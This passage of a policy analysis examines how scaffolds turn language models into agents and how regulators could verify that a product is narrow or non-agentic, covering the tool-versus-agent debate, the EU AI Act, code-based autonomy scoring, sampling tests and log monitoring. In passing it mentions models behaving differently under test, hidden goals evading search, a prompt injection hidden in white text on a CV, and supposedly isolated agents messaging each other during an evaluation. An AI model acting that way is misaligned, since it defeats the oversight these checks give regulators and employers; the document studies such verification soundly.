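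The code has since become shorter. SWE-agent, a coding agent released in 2024, had special commands for searching and editing files, which helped the models of that time. In 2025 its developers published a version with a core of about a hundred lines. It gives the model a single operation, running a command on the computer, because newer models can work without the special commands.

### How much the scaffold changes

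The SWE-agent team tested the same model with and without a loop on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software projects. Without the loop, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fix in one attempt without running anything. It fixed 1.3% of the bugs. Inside SWE-agent, where it could search, edit and run code, the same model fixed 12.5%.

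On a smaller set of 300 bugs, the researchers also tried a loop with only an ordinary command line. The baseline fixed 2.7%, the plain loop 11% and SWE-agent 18%. A little over half of SWE-agent's gain over the baseline therefore came from the plain loop, and the rest from better commands. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, is long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the baseline had no loop.

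More recent measurements compare one loop with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, both published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text and reasoning available to the model at each step. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

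The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare them row by row.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With maximum reasoning effort in both harnesses, the gap between them is 36 points, and the better result cost less, about $17,300 instead of $26,100. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra did far better in the second harness than at maximum effort in the first. The gap shows how much an agent's performance can depend on what the loop feeds back to the model. It does not measure the step from tool to agent, since both harnesses are loops.

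OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make the explanation more credible.

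A law that classifies models by a test score therefore has to specify the harness. If the threshold were 50%, Astra at medium effort would fall below it in one harness and far above it in the other. The scores are also easy to misreport. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

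A model may also write part of its own scaffold. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code, and ARC Prize found that it built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another to model the guards' patrols. An inspector who read the scaffold beforehand would not have seen these tools.

### What a loop cannot supply

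A loop gives a model more attempts, a memory and access to tools. If the model cannot write a working program or recognise that a step has failed, it will mostly produce a longer series of failures, as Auto-GPT often did. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also suggest that results depend heavily on the model. In the same standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the difference comes from the models. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol still reached only 38.3%, while Astra scored above 96% at every effort setting. Those two results come from different sets of games, so the comparison is rough, but better memory clearly did not bring Sol up to Astra's level.

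Many current models are also already trained to work in a loop. OpenAI says that it trains its models to reason privately before they reply or call a tool, and that it keeps this reasoning as a conversation continues. The standard harness discarded this reasoning, which the model had been trained to rely on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model for computer use and for tasks that people want to delegate. A chatbot built on such a model is a tool only because nobody has connected it to other systems yet.

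Developers of the strongest models on sale have therefore already done most of the work of turning them into agents. A legal test like the FCC's reading of "capacity" would cover nearly all of these models.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

The argument over whether tools are a stable category predates today's language models. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed it by email with the programmer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky imagined an extremely intelligent system that worked like Google Maps. His pseudocode predicted the outcome of each possible action, scored the outcomes against what the user wanted and ended with an instruction to report the best action.

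In the published emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) nearly agree on how easily this system could become an agent. Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to add a main loop that used the predictor to maximise some quantity. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because a program that could only send data over the internet might accomplish less than a well-funded person. He worried more about a greedy or malicious user who simply followed the system's advice.

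In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI, Karnofsky (2012) distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would best achieve an aim, given their data. A tool summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky argued that a programmer can always choose the tool version, because nearly all modern software keeps the calculation separate from the step that follows. He expected that version to be far safer, since a program that only displays its calculations has no reason to trick anyone.

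The separation that reassured Karnofsky is a problem for a legislature, because if the last step is easy to swap, anyone who has the program can choose the agent version. Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that this would defy conventional wisdom about safety, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. On this view, the stability of the category depends on how well the people who have the software are controlled.

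He also described a gradual route from tool to agent. A developer might at first let a tool collect data under human review, then drop particular review steps once they prove unnecessary. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to do something similar when they turn off approvals. Each change may be sensible by itself, so there may be no obvious point when the developer should tell a regulator that the tool has become an agent.

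An early forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan should use the most effective resources the tool's owner has. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act, even if the tool doesn't want anything. A mundane example today is a user who asks a capable chatbot how to automate her filing and may get a working scaffold that lets the chatbot do it.

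### Economic pressure

In the best-known reply to Karnofsky, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents will beat tools in the market even if tools are safer. For example, customers would rather be driven to their destination than be given directions and drive themselves.

Gwern's argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If human review takes a share $h$ of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most $1/h$ times faster. Suppose the tax product takes ten minutes to prepare a return and an accountant takes ten minutes to check it. Then $h$ is one half, and even an infinitely fast product would only double the number of returns per day. As the software gets faster, the accountant's check takes up a larger share of the total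 time, and her employer has more reason to remove her from the process.

The person may also stop contributing much to the decisions. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with chess programs. At first, strong players chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they mainly picked among its suggestions, and by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks. The experiment in which most testers approved a dangerous command suggests that people supervising coding agents can also end up contributing little.

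This argument is stronger in some fields than in others. A trading firm loses money with every millisecond of human delay, but a taxpayer who files once a year loses little by waiting a day for her accountant. Chess also has an undisputed winner, so everyone can see when the human has become a liability. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents. A rule that made companies pay for what their agents do would also change their incentives. Economic pressure is therefore a reason to expect tools to be turned into agents, but it doesn't prove that nobody can prevent it.

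Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful, because a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what data to study, how long to compute and when to consult outside sources. An agent can also do everything a tool can, by taking no action except to answer. This argument stretches the word "action" to cover choices inside a computation, such as which part of a sentence to focus on. Such choices may make a model more intelligent, but they do not make it an agent in any sense a statute is likely to use. The argument is more relevant to the law when the useful action is external, as when a coding model tests its own program.

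For some years the evidence was mixed. A contributor to the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* thought both camps had been "fairly wrong", because single systems had become useful for far more tasks than the tool camp expected but were still "extremely non-agentic". The contributor thought agents would probably come later, and they have.

That sequence creates a difficulty for any law that favours tools. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, another forum post, considers the natural policy of restricting agents while promoting language models that only give advice. It objects that researchers will build agents anyway, and that better advisory models will make those agents more capable from the start. The post therefore raises the possibility of speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on tools that plan. That conclusion is drastic for such an uncertain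 forecast, but a law that favours tools does encourage companies to build the component that a loop needs most.

### Scientist AI

Karnofsky's tool could be any very capable system with the last step left out. Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", by contrast, is an attempt to design a model that is non-agentic throughout. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and argues that a system needs all three to threaten human control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no persistent goals, and its only permitted action is to output a probability. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

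Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then using an outside scaffold to carry out the answers. Feeding new observations back in would make the result aware of its situation. This is the same loop as the accountant's, with a different model. They note that the user might do this inadvertently.

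The main technical remedy Bengio and colleagues propose is to have a second copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer, and to withhold the answer if the estimated probability of harm is too high. This could stop someone who reaches the model through the developer's website. It would do less against someone who has the weights and can run the model without the second copy. Bengio and colleagues say that technical solutions alone cannot deal with these risks, and they also call for legislation and international treaties.

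LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, has since worked out part of the case in detail. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether training could accidentally produce a predictor with hidden goals of its own. They propose two safeguards:

- The training data would separate facts from what people have said. A developer would not train the model on the sentence "X is true" but on the record that a certain author wrote it, with the truth of X as something to estimate. The model should then learn to explain human goals and deceptions without imitating them.
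- Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A forecast that caused a bank run and so came true would earn the model nothing.

From these and some further assumptions, the LawZero paper derives a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \cdot R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, before training favours any of them. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were ten, the probability would be at most one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ and $C$ should both be small, because causing a serious disaster would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training would reward them. But their argument is mathematical, not experimental,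 and they have not yet specified an algorithm for preparing the data.

The guarantee also covers only the predictor. The paper excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of it, and states that the guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agent. In the paper's own design, a scaffold supplies whatever agency a task needs, in code that people can audit, and the predictor checks proposed actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch while the Scientist AI forecasts what would happen. A regulator could truthfully certify that model as non-agentic even though it would be part of a system that acts.

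Scientist AI could still make a non-agentic category more meaningful. If it works, a model in that category would have no goals of its own when placed in a scaffold. The same can't be said of models trained on human text and rewarded for pleasing people. The category would then indicate something about how the model behaves when left alone, but much less about what its next owner will do with it.

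### Two replies in EU law

European law addresses the conversion of tools into agents in two ways. Article 25 of the AI Act can make the person who changes a system responsible for it, and the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat linked systems as one.

The European Commission's May 2026 draft summarises the three ways a customer or other third party can take on a provider's duties under Article 25(1). That party can put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or change the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. The Commission said in the draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 to explain all three in more detail.

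None of the three depends on agency. A customer who puts the tax chatbot in a loop and lets it file returns unattended has turned a tool into an agent, but filing a private client's return does not appear to be a listed high-risk use, so Article 25 does not apply. An employer who asks an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants may become a provider without writing any code. Adding a loop matters most when the system is already high-risk. An employer who connects recruitment software to email so that it rejects applicants by itself could be making a substantial modification, unless the original maker had planned for it.

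According to WSGR Data Advisor, a site run by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the draft also has a rule on linked systems, which treats several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system in which each one's output influences decisions. Its example is a group of AI agents that supply data to a decision-making system. A company could not avoid the high-risk class by having one agent collect facts about applicants, another summarise them and a third produce the score, and then describing the first two as clerical. SCHUFA relied on a similar division when it argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision.

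Both rules work best against a business customer. Suppose a recruitment firm buys a general office assistant, whose maker consistently excludes recruitment from its permitted uses, and links it to those data-collecting agents. The combination is high-risk, and the firm becomes its provider. An authority can find and question the firm, which has an address, contracts and records of what it connected. However, the firm may lack the technical information it needs to comply. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate and share that information, but not if the provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. By excluding recruitment, the assistant's maker can therefore avoid having to help the firm.

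A hobbyist mostly falls outside both rules. If she writes a scaffold that reorganises her own files, it has no high-risk purpose, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities from the duties of deployers (the organisations and people who use AI systems). This seems right for her files but less satisfactory if her agent breaks into somebody's server, although ordinary criminal law and liability rules would still apply. If she instead publishes a free program that ranks job applicants, she could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to manage its risks, write technical documentation, register it in an EU database and monitor it after release. One person working in her spare time could hardly do all this, and a regulator might never hear of her.

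When a model's weights are openly released, the work of turning it into an agent can be split among several people. For example, one company publishes a model, a volunteer publishes a hundred-line scaffold, and a small employer downloads both to screen job applicants. The linked-systems approach supports treating the combination as a single high-risk system, but it does not ensure that any of the parties understands the whole system. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do not make the volunteer responsible for the model. They treat someone who modifies a model as its provider if the further training uses more than about a third of the original compute, and writing a scaffold uses no training compute.

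That leaves the employer, who combined the model and the scaffold for a high-risk purpose. The employer has to document both, although others built them. The model's developer may not have prepared documentation for companies that build on it, because the Act waives that duty for openly released models unless they pose systemic risk. An authority can order the employer to stop using the agent, but it cannot recall the model or the scaffold, so other employers can still download them.

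## How could a regulator check that a system fits its category?

Suppose a statute gives lighter duties to AI products that are narrow and passive. A company that sells software for screening job applications tells the regulator that its product qualifies because it is narrow and takes no actions on its own. The software reads CVs and returns a score and a comment, and a recruiter decides what happens to each applicant.

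An inspector can check the part about actions mostly by examining the software around the rented model, because that software turns the model's output into actions. Narrowness is harder to check, since the model may be able to do many things that the company never uses it for. The regulator can draw on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Access needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
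| Documents | What the company has committed itself to | Manuals, advertising, contracts, technical files | The company writes them, and they go out of date |
| Code and settings | Which actions the software can carry out, and which need approval | Source code, configuration, list of connected accounts | The model's choices and the users' settings are not in the code |
| Behavioural tests | That the product can do something | A working copy, sometimes the model's weights | A clean result does not prove that an ability is absent |
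| Monitoring | What the product did in use | Logs, and some way to check that they are complete | The harm may come before the evidence |

### Documents

An official can ask for the company's documents before the product goes on sale, and they take little effort to read. If the manual states that a recruiter reviews every application but a sales video shows the software rejecting hundreds of people overnight, the official has found a contradiction without running the software. California's DMV relied on this kind of evidence against Tesla.

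Precise statements are more useful than general ones. An official can disprove "the product has no access to any email account" by finding one account it can access, whereas almost any product could be called "an assistive tool". Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an inventory of what their agent does. They list the typical actions of a recruitment agent, which screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews through a calendar, drafts emails and conducts first interviews by chat. It connects to the employer's applicant database, calendar, email and internal staff records.

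The screening company could state, for each item on that list, whether its product does it. The official could then ask a few employers which accounts they have opened for the product, to get evidence from someone other than the company that wants the lighter duties.

Documents often fail because nobody updates them. An engineer may connect the product to a calendar in March, while the technical file still describes the January version. Documents are also weak evidence of narrowness, because the company rents a model it did not train and may not know what else the model can do.

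Such statements also have no settled format yet. Nannini and colleagues report that the EU's draft standard on risk management requires providers to take account of a system's level of autonomy. As of early 2026, the standard was still a confidential working draft, and the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year.

### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues propose scoring an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code, which passes messages between the model, its tools and the user. The inspector never runs the agent, so the inspection costs little and the agent cannot do damage during it.

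The method scores an agent on five attributes, each at one of three levels. Actions and environment determine the agent's impact, while orchestration, human approval and observability determine how much oversight people have. Cihon and colleagues tried it on ten open-source applications built with AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents. Three researchers scored each application and then agreed on a result. The numbers in brackets show how many applications were at each level.

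| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Specific tools set up in advance (2) | Can run any code (8) | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power (1) | A container that shields the host computer (2) | Internet and the host computer (7) | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps (2) | Flexible but finite (5) | No set end (3) | 0.67 |
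| Human approval | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) | 0.47 |

Much of the work is looking up settings. AutoGen, for example, has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Another setting controls whether an agent may run code, and the researchers gave an application the top score for actions unless its developer had explicitly turned code execution off. This presumption works against the developer, who can remove it by writing one line of code.

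The scores distinguish products that a statute based only on human approval would treat the same. GraphRag_Ollama and GPT-Academic both scored as always consulting the user. But GPT-Academic received the highest scores for actions, environment and orchestration, since it can run any code with access to the internet and the host computer. GraphRag_Ollama works in a constrained environment and follows a fixed sequence.

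The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. It was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, the attribute on which the screening company's claim depends. One reason for the low figure is that developers can write their own tools or add a second framework, so an inspector who looks only for AutoGen's settings will miss some actions. Kappa also tends to be low when most cases fall in one class, as they do here, so the raters may have agreed more often than 0.30 suggests. All these figures are imprecise because they come from only ten applications.

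It is also unclear how to score human approval. Cihon and colleagues describe both GraphRag_Ollama and another application, Dream Team, as having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that do the work without one. Yet they scored GraphRag_Ollama as always consulting the user and Dream Team as never doing so. The difference may be justified, for example if the person provides the main input in one and is only a fallback in the other, but an official would need a rule for choosing the score. Cihon and colleagues themselves ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click.

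### What the code leaves out

Code inspection cannot show what the model will do. If the screening company replaced its model with a much stronger one, every score would stay the same. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses behaviour that emerges only in use, and that it cannot assess whether the person who approves an agent's actions is competent to do so.

Inspecting the code also doesn't show how users set their options. Suppose the screening software has an option, off by default, to reject everyone who scores below 4. An inspector can find the option in the code but can't tell how many employers have turned it on. The default is still useful information, because most of the developers in the AutoGen trial kept the framework's defaults. Composio was an exception and consistently ran its agents' code outside the protective container. An inspector with little time could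 start with the places where a developer has overridden a safe default.

A product may also act through someone else's software. The screening program might only send a number to the employer's applicant database, which then rejects everyone below 4. The code the inspector reads would support the company's claim, even though no person decides anything. SCHUFA's scores affected loan applicants in much the same way.

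Unlike documents and tests, code can provide good evidence that an action is impossible. If the model can act only through a function that accepts a number from 1 to 10 and displays it, and the product has no password for any email account, then the model cannot send an email however it behaves, unless the software has a security flaw. Nannini and colleagues recommend putting limits on an agent's permissions outside the language model. This helps a regulator because an inspector can then check the limits by reading ordinary code, without having to predict what the model will do.

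To check that a system fits its category, a regulator needs the source code, which companies guard as a trade secret, and some assurance that the version it inspects is the one in use. If the product runs on the company's own servers, the company could change the code soon after the inspection.

### Weapons that differ only in their software

Arms control researchers have studied this last problem for more than a decade, because a software change can turn a remotely operated weapon into an autonomous one. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

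The same drone can fit the definition of an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack.

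The Department of Defense deals with this partly by considering every mode a weapon has. With some exceptions, mainly for defensive systems, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces use it. So does an autonomous version of a weapon that was not autonomous before. But a semi-autonomous weapon does not need this review if no mode is "intended" to be autonomous, so the maker's or user's purpose still matters.

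When the software changes, the directive requires testers to look for new operating states, and officials can order extra tests of each. The department can enforce such rules because it buys the weapons and can demand any access it wants, but a regulator of commercial software rarely has that much power.

The directive may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. No new version appears to have been published by early October. CSIS wants the definition to include software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. Otherwise, an inspector who examined a single drone could find no autonomy in it, because the software that chose the target was running somewhere else.

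### Records that prove human control

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) examines how states could verify a treaty that banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely operated ones. It concludes that verifying the absence of an autonomous option in software is "virtually impossible", and that armed forces would find the attempt far too intrusive. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that even if inspectors read the program and found nothing wrong, the state could upload a different version soon afterwards.

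They therefore propose checking attacks after they happen. An international organisation would run the scheme, which relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of her hands on the controls, the commands she gave, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
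2. The state keeps this record. A sealed device of known design, called a "glass box", stores the record's hash and the time of the command.
3. The station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors regularly collect the hashes, which contain no military secrets.
5. If the organisation later questions an attack, the state hands over the record. The inspectors recalculate the hash and check that the command came before the shot.

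The state cannot alter the record afterwards without being caught, but the hash offers less protection against a record that was misleading from the start. For example, software could choose the target and prompt an operator to press the button at the right moment. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. They also criticise the Pentagon's 2012 directive for leaving unclear what it means to "select" a target, since an operator might have to move a cursor over it or might only have to say "Go".

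One proposal would require an unmistakable physical action from the operator and enough information for the commander to judge the attack without relying on the machine's assessment. A video can show whether the operator pressed a button, but it is much harder to establish whether the commander understood what was on the screen. The same difficulty arises with a taxpayer who clicks "Submit".

A state could also leave a weapon out of the scheme. To detect this, Altmann suggests looking for attacks that come too quickly for a human decision, or for swarms that split into more groups than a plausible number of operators could control. Inspectors could investigate these cases and a random selection of other attacks. He says the scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

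Gubrud and Altmann expect that a state would struggle to hide the large test programmes that a powerful autonomous weapon needs. That does not hold for commercial AI, because a programmer can write and test a scaffold in an afternoon. But their record-keeping method would be easier to use on commercial products, because the equipment is not in combat and the company using it has less to keep secret than an army.

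Suppose the screening product starts emailing rejections once a recruiter has confirmed them. The software could record when the recruiter opened each CV and when she confirmed the rejection, and send the regulator only a hash of that record, so that applicants' details stay with the employer. The employer's mail server would provide an independent count, like the glass box on the weapon. If the server sent 500 rejections and the software recorded 420 confirmations, 80 applicants were rejected without confirmation. If all 420 confirmations came within the same two minutes, the recruiter can hardly have read the CVs.

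### Testing for an ability that should be absent

An evaluator can disprove the claim that a product is narrow by getting it to do one task outside its purpose. If she pastes a contract into the CV form, asks for a translation and gets one, the product can do more than screen CVs. If she doesn't get one, she has learned much less, because a different request might have worked.

Suppose she makes 300 independent attempts to get the product to leave its task, and it never does. If the true probability of failure on each attempt is $p$, the probability of 300 clean runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with her result, she sets this equal to 5%:

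$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

She can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the product fails in no more than about 1% of cases. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. If employers use the product a million times, it may never fail, but her tests cannot rule out as many as 10,000 failures.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a million uses |
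|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Automated tests use few enough resources that 30,000 runs may be realistic for a program that scores CVs, but that many would be much less realistic for an agent that works for hours on each task.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Submitting the same CV 300 times is little better than submitting it once. An evaluator who tests only ordinary CVs won't learn how the system responds to one that hides an instruction to the model in white text on a white page. A determined applicant will also keep looking for an instruction that works, so the failure rate on typical CVs is a poor guide to whether the applicant will succeed. Models may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

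### How hard the evaluator tries

Whether an evaluator finds an ability also depends on elicitation, the effort she makes to bring it out. A model that fails when she simply asks may succeed if she gives it a worked example, several attempts, suitable tools or further training. In the SWE-agent experiments, the same model fixed far more software bugs inside a loop than without one. An evaluator who had tested it only without a loop would have reported that it could hardly repair software.

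A report that the product "cannot write programs" therefore means little unless it describes what the evaluator tried, for how long and with what access. How much she should try depends on which kind of narrowness the statute requires. If the law concerns what users can get the product to do, she should have the same access as a user and try to get past the filters. If it concerns what the model is able to do, she has to remove the filters and the standing instruction, and probably train the model a little further. Brief training partly restored skills that Michaud and colleagues had removed from some of their small networks, so a test without training could miss an ability that is easy to recover.

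The screening company cannot provide that access, because it only rents the model. The evaluator would need the large developer's cooperation, but the developer may gain nothing from helping a customer qualify for lighter duties and may not want outsiders to handle its weights.

A search for hidden goals has the same weakness as a search for hidden abilities. It gives only a lower bound on goal-directedness, so a system may have goals that the search failed to find.

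### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof about properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. This doesn't make checking software hopeless, because a procedure can still give correct answers for some programs.

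A similar argument shows that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send an email. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to find out whether any program P ever finishes. They would write a new program that runs P in isolation, ignores its output, and sends an email only if P finishes, then check whether the new program ever sends an email. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

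The argument rules out a checker that is always right, always gives an answer and works on every program. A regulator can do without one of these three properties. For instance, an automatic tool could return "safe" only when it has a proof, and "unknown" otherwise. It would turn away some harmless products, but their developers could simplify them and apply again.

Particular programs can also be easy to judge. An inspector can establish that the version of the screening product that can only display a number from 1 to 10 cannot send an email. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because she has to examine just one program. A company that wants the lighter duties can choose to build a product that is easy to check.

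The theorem is not the main obstacle to checking a language model either. It concerns idealised programs with unlimited memory, whereas a model's network has a fixed size and reads a limited amount of text on each call, so in principle someone could test every possible input. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive $50{,}000^{1000}$ different inputs of 1,000 tokens, a number with about 4,700 digits. That is too many to test, and nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model's weights to prove that it fits its category.

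The theorem is more relevant to agents that write and run their own programs. An inspector who certified such an agent by its code would be judging programs that do not exist yet. She could much more easily check the permissions of the computer that will run them.

### Monitoring after release

Once employers are using the screening product, the regulator can look at what it does in practice. A useful log would include every tool request by the model, every approval and every change of settings. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The format also matters, since Cihon and colleagues found it hard to distinguish logs that only help developers fix faults from records that show users what an agent is doing.

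The arithmetic of 300 clean runs is more useful here than in the laboratory, because the sample comes from real use. Suppose an employer rejected 50,000 applicants in a year and an official picks 300 of them at random. If the logs show that a recruiter opened the CV in all 300 cases, she can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the rejected applicants, or 500 people, had CVs that no recruiter opened. She still has to check that the logs are complete and have not been falsified, which is why an outside count such as the mail server's is so valuable.

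Outsiders could help the regulator if an agent attached an identifier to its requests, a label that lets a website or another company recognise the agent and find out who is responsible for it. If a calendar service received a request with the screening product's identifier, the regulator would know that the company's claim was false. A lack of such requests would be weaker evidence that the claim was true, because somebody could remove the label or never attach one.

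Companies may also have to report accidents. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system generally has to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Reporting works better for a deleted database than for a job applicant wrongly rejected by software, because the applicant will usually never learn of the mistake and her rejection may not count as a serious incident.

Monitoring can also reveal a company's good-faith mistakes, such as declaring that agents are isolated when they are not. METR's August 2026 investigation found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a security evaluation in which hundreds of them attacked the company Hugging Face.

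### When a product drifts out of its category

A product can stop fitting its category without anyone intending it. The large developer may update the rented model, an employer may turn on the option to reject low scores, or recruiters may gradually stop reading the CVs. The AI Act addresses part of this problem with its rules on "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues say that such changes are particularly hard to distinguish from anticipated adaptive behaviour when the system is an agent.

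For example, the screening company could plan for its scores to shift as the software learns from recruiters' corrections. If the software also learned to give a low score to anyone with a gap in employment, it would be hard to tell whether the plan covered this. It would help if the company ran the same 1,000 test CVs through every new version and reported how many scores had changed, although a fixed set will miss problems with new kinds of application.

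The recruiters' habits can change even if the software doesn't. Suppose they changed the software's recommendation for 15% of applicants in the first month and for 0.5% a year later. The software may have become more accurate, or the recruiters may have stopped checking it. To find out, the regulator could insert a few obviously wrong scores and count how many the recruiters correct, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its experiment on coding agents. If the recruiters correct almost none of them, the product is in practice making the decisions, even if its code and manual suggest otherwise.

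The US Defense Department's directive covers both sources of change by requiring monitoring to identify when a change in a weapon's design or operating environment calls for new tests. The armed forces can withdraw a weapon until the tests are over. A regulator who reclassified the screening product would have to decide whether employers who had reorganised their recruitment around it could keep using it in the meantime.

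### Who would do the checking

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with the law, do much of this work. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act gives them access to the provider's documentation and to the data used for training and testing. They can demand the source code, which is the best evidence of whether a product can act, only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

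The Act also lets an authority examine a system that its provider has declared exempt from the high-risk class, but only if the authority has sufficient reason to suspect a misclassification. A complaint from an employer or advertising that contradicts the provider's claim might be enough. Without such evidence, a false claim in a well-written technical file could go unexamined for years. A provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties can be fined.

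An authority with good powers still needs people who can read a scaffold. Cihon and colleagues suggest that AI could help grade code, so inspectors could cover every open-source application built with a framework such as AutoGen. This would save a lot of time, but someone would have to check the AI's grades, especially on actions, where the three human raters agreed least.

Some American states are turning to private auditors. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of AI auditors. An official can use a registry to identify an auditor, but she also needs to know what the auditor was allowed to see. One auditor might read the screening company's manual while another reads its code and samples its logs, and both could certify that the product takes no actions. Audits also won't reach a company that wrongly decides it doesn't need one, as New York's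 Local Law 144 showed.

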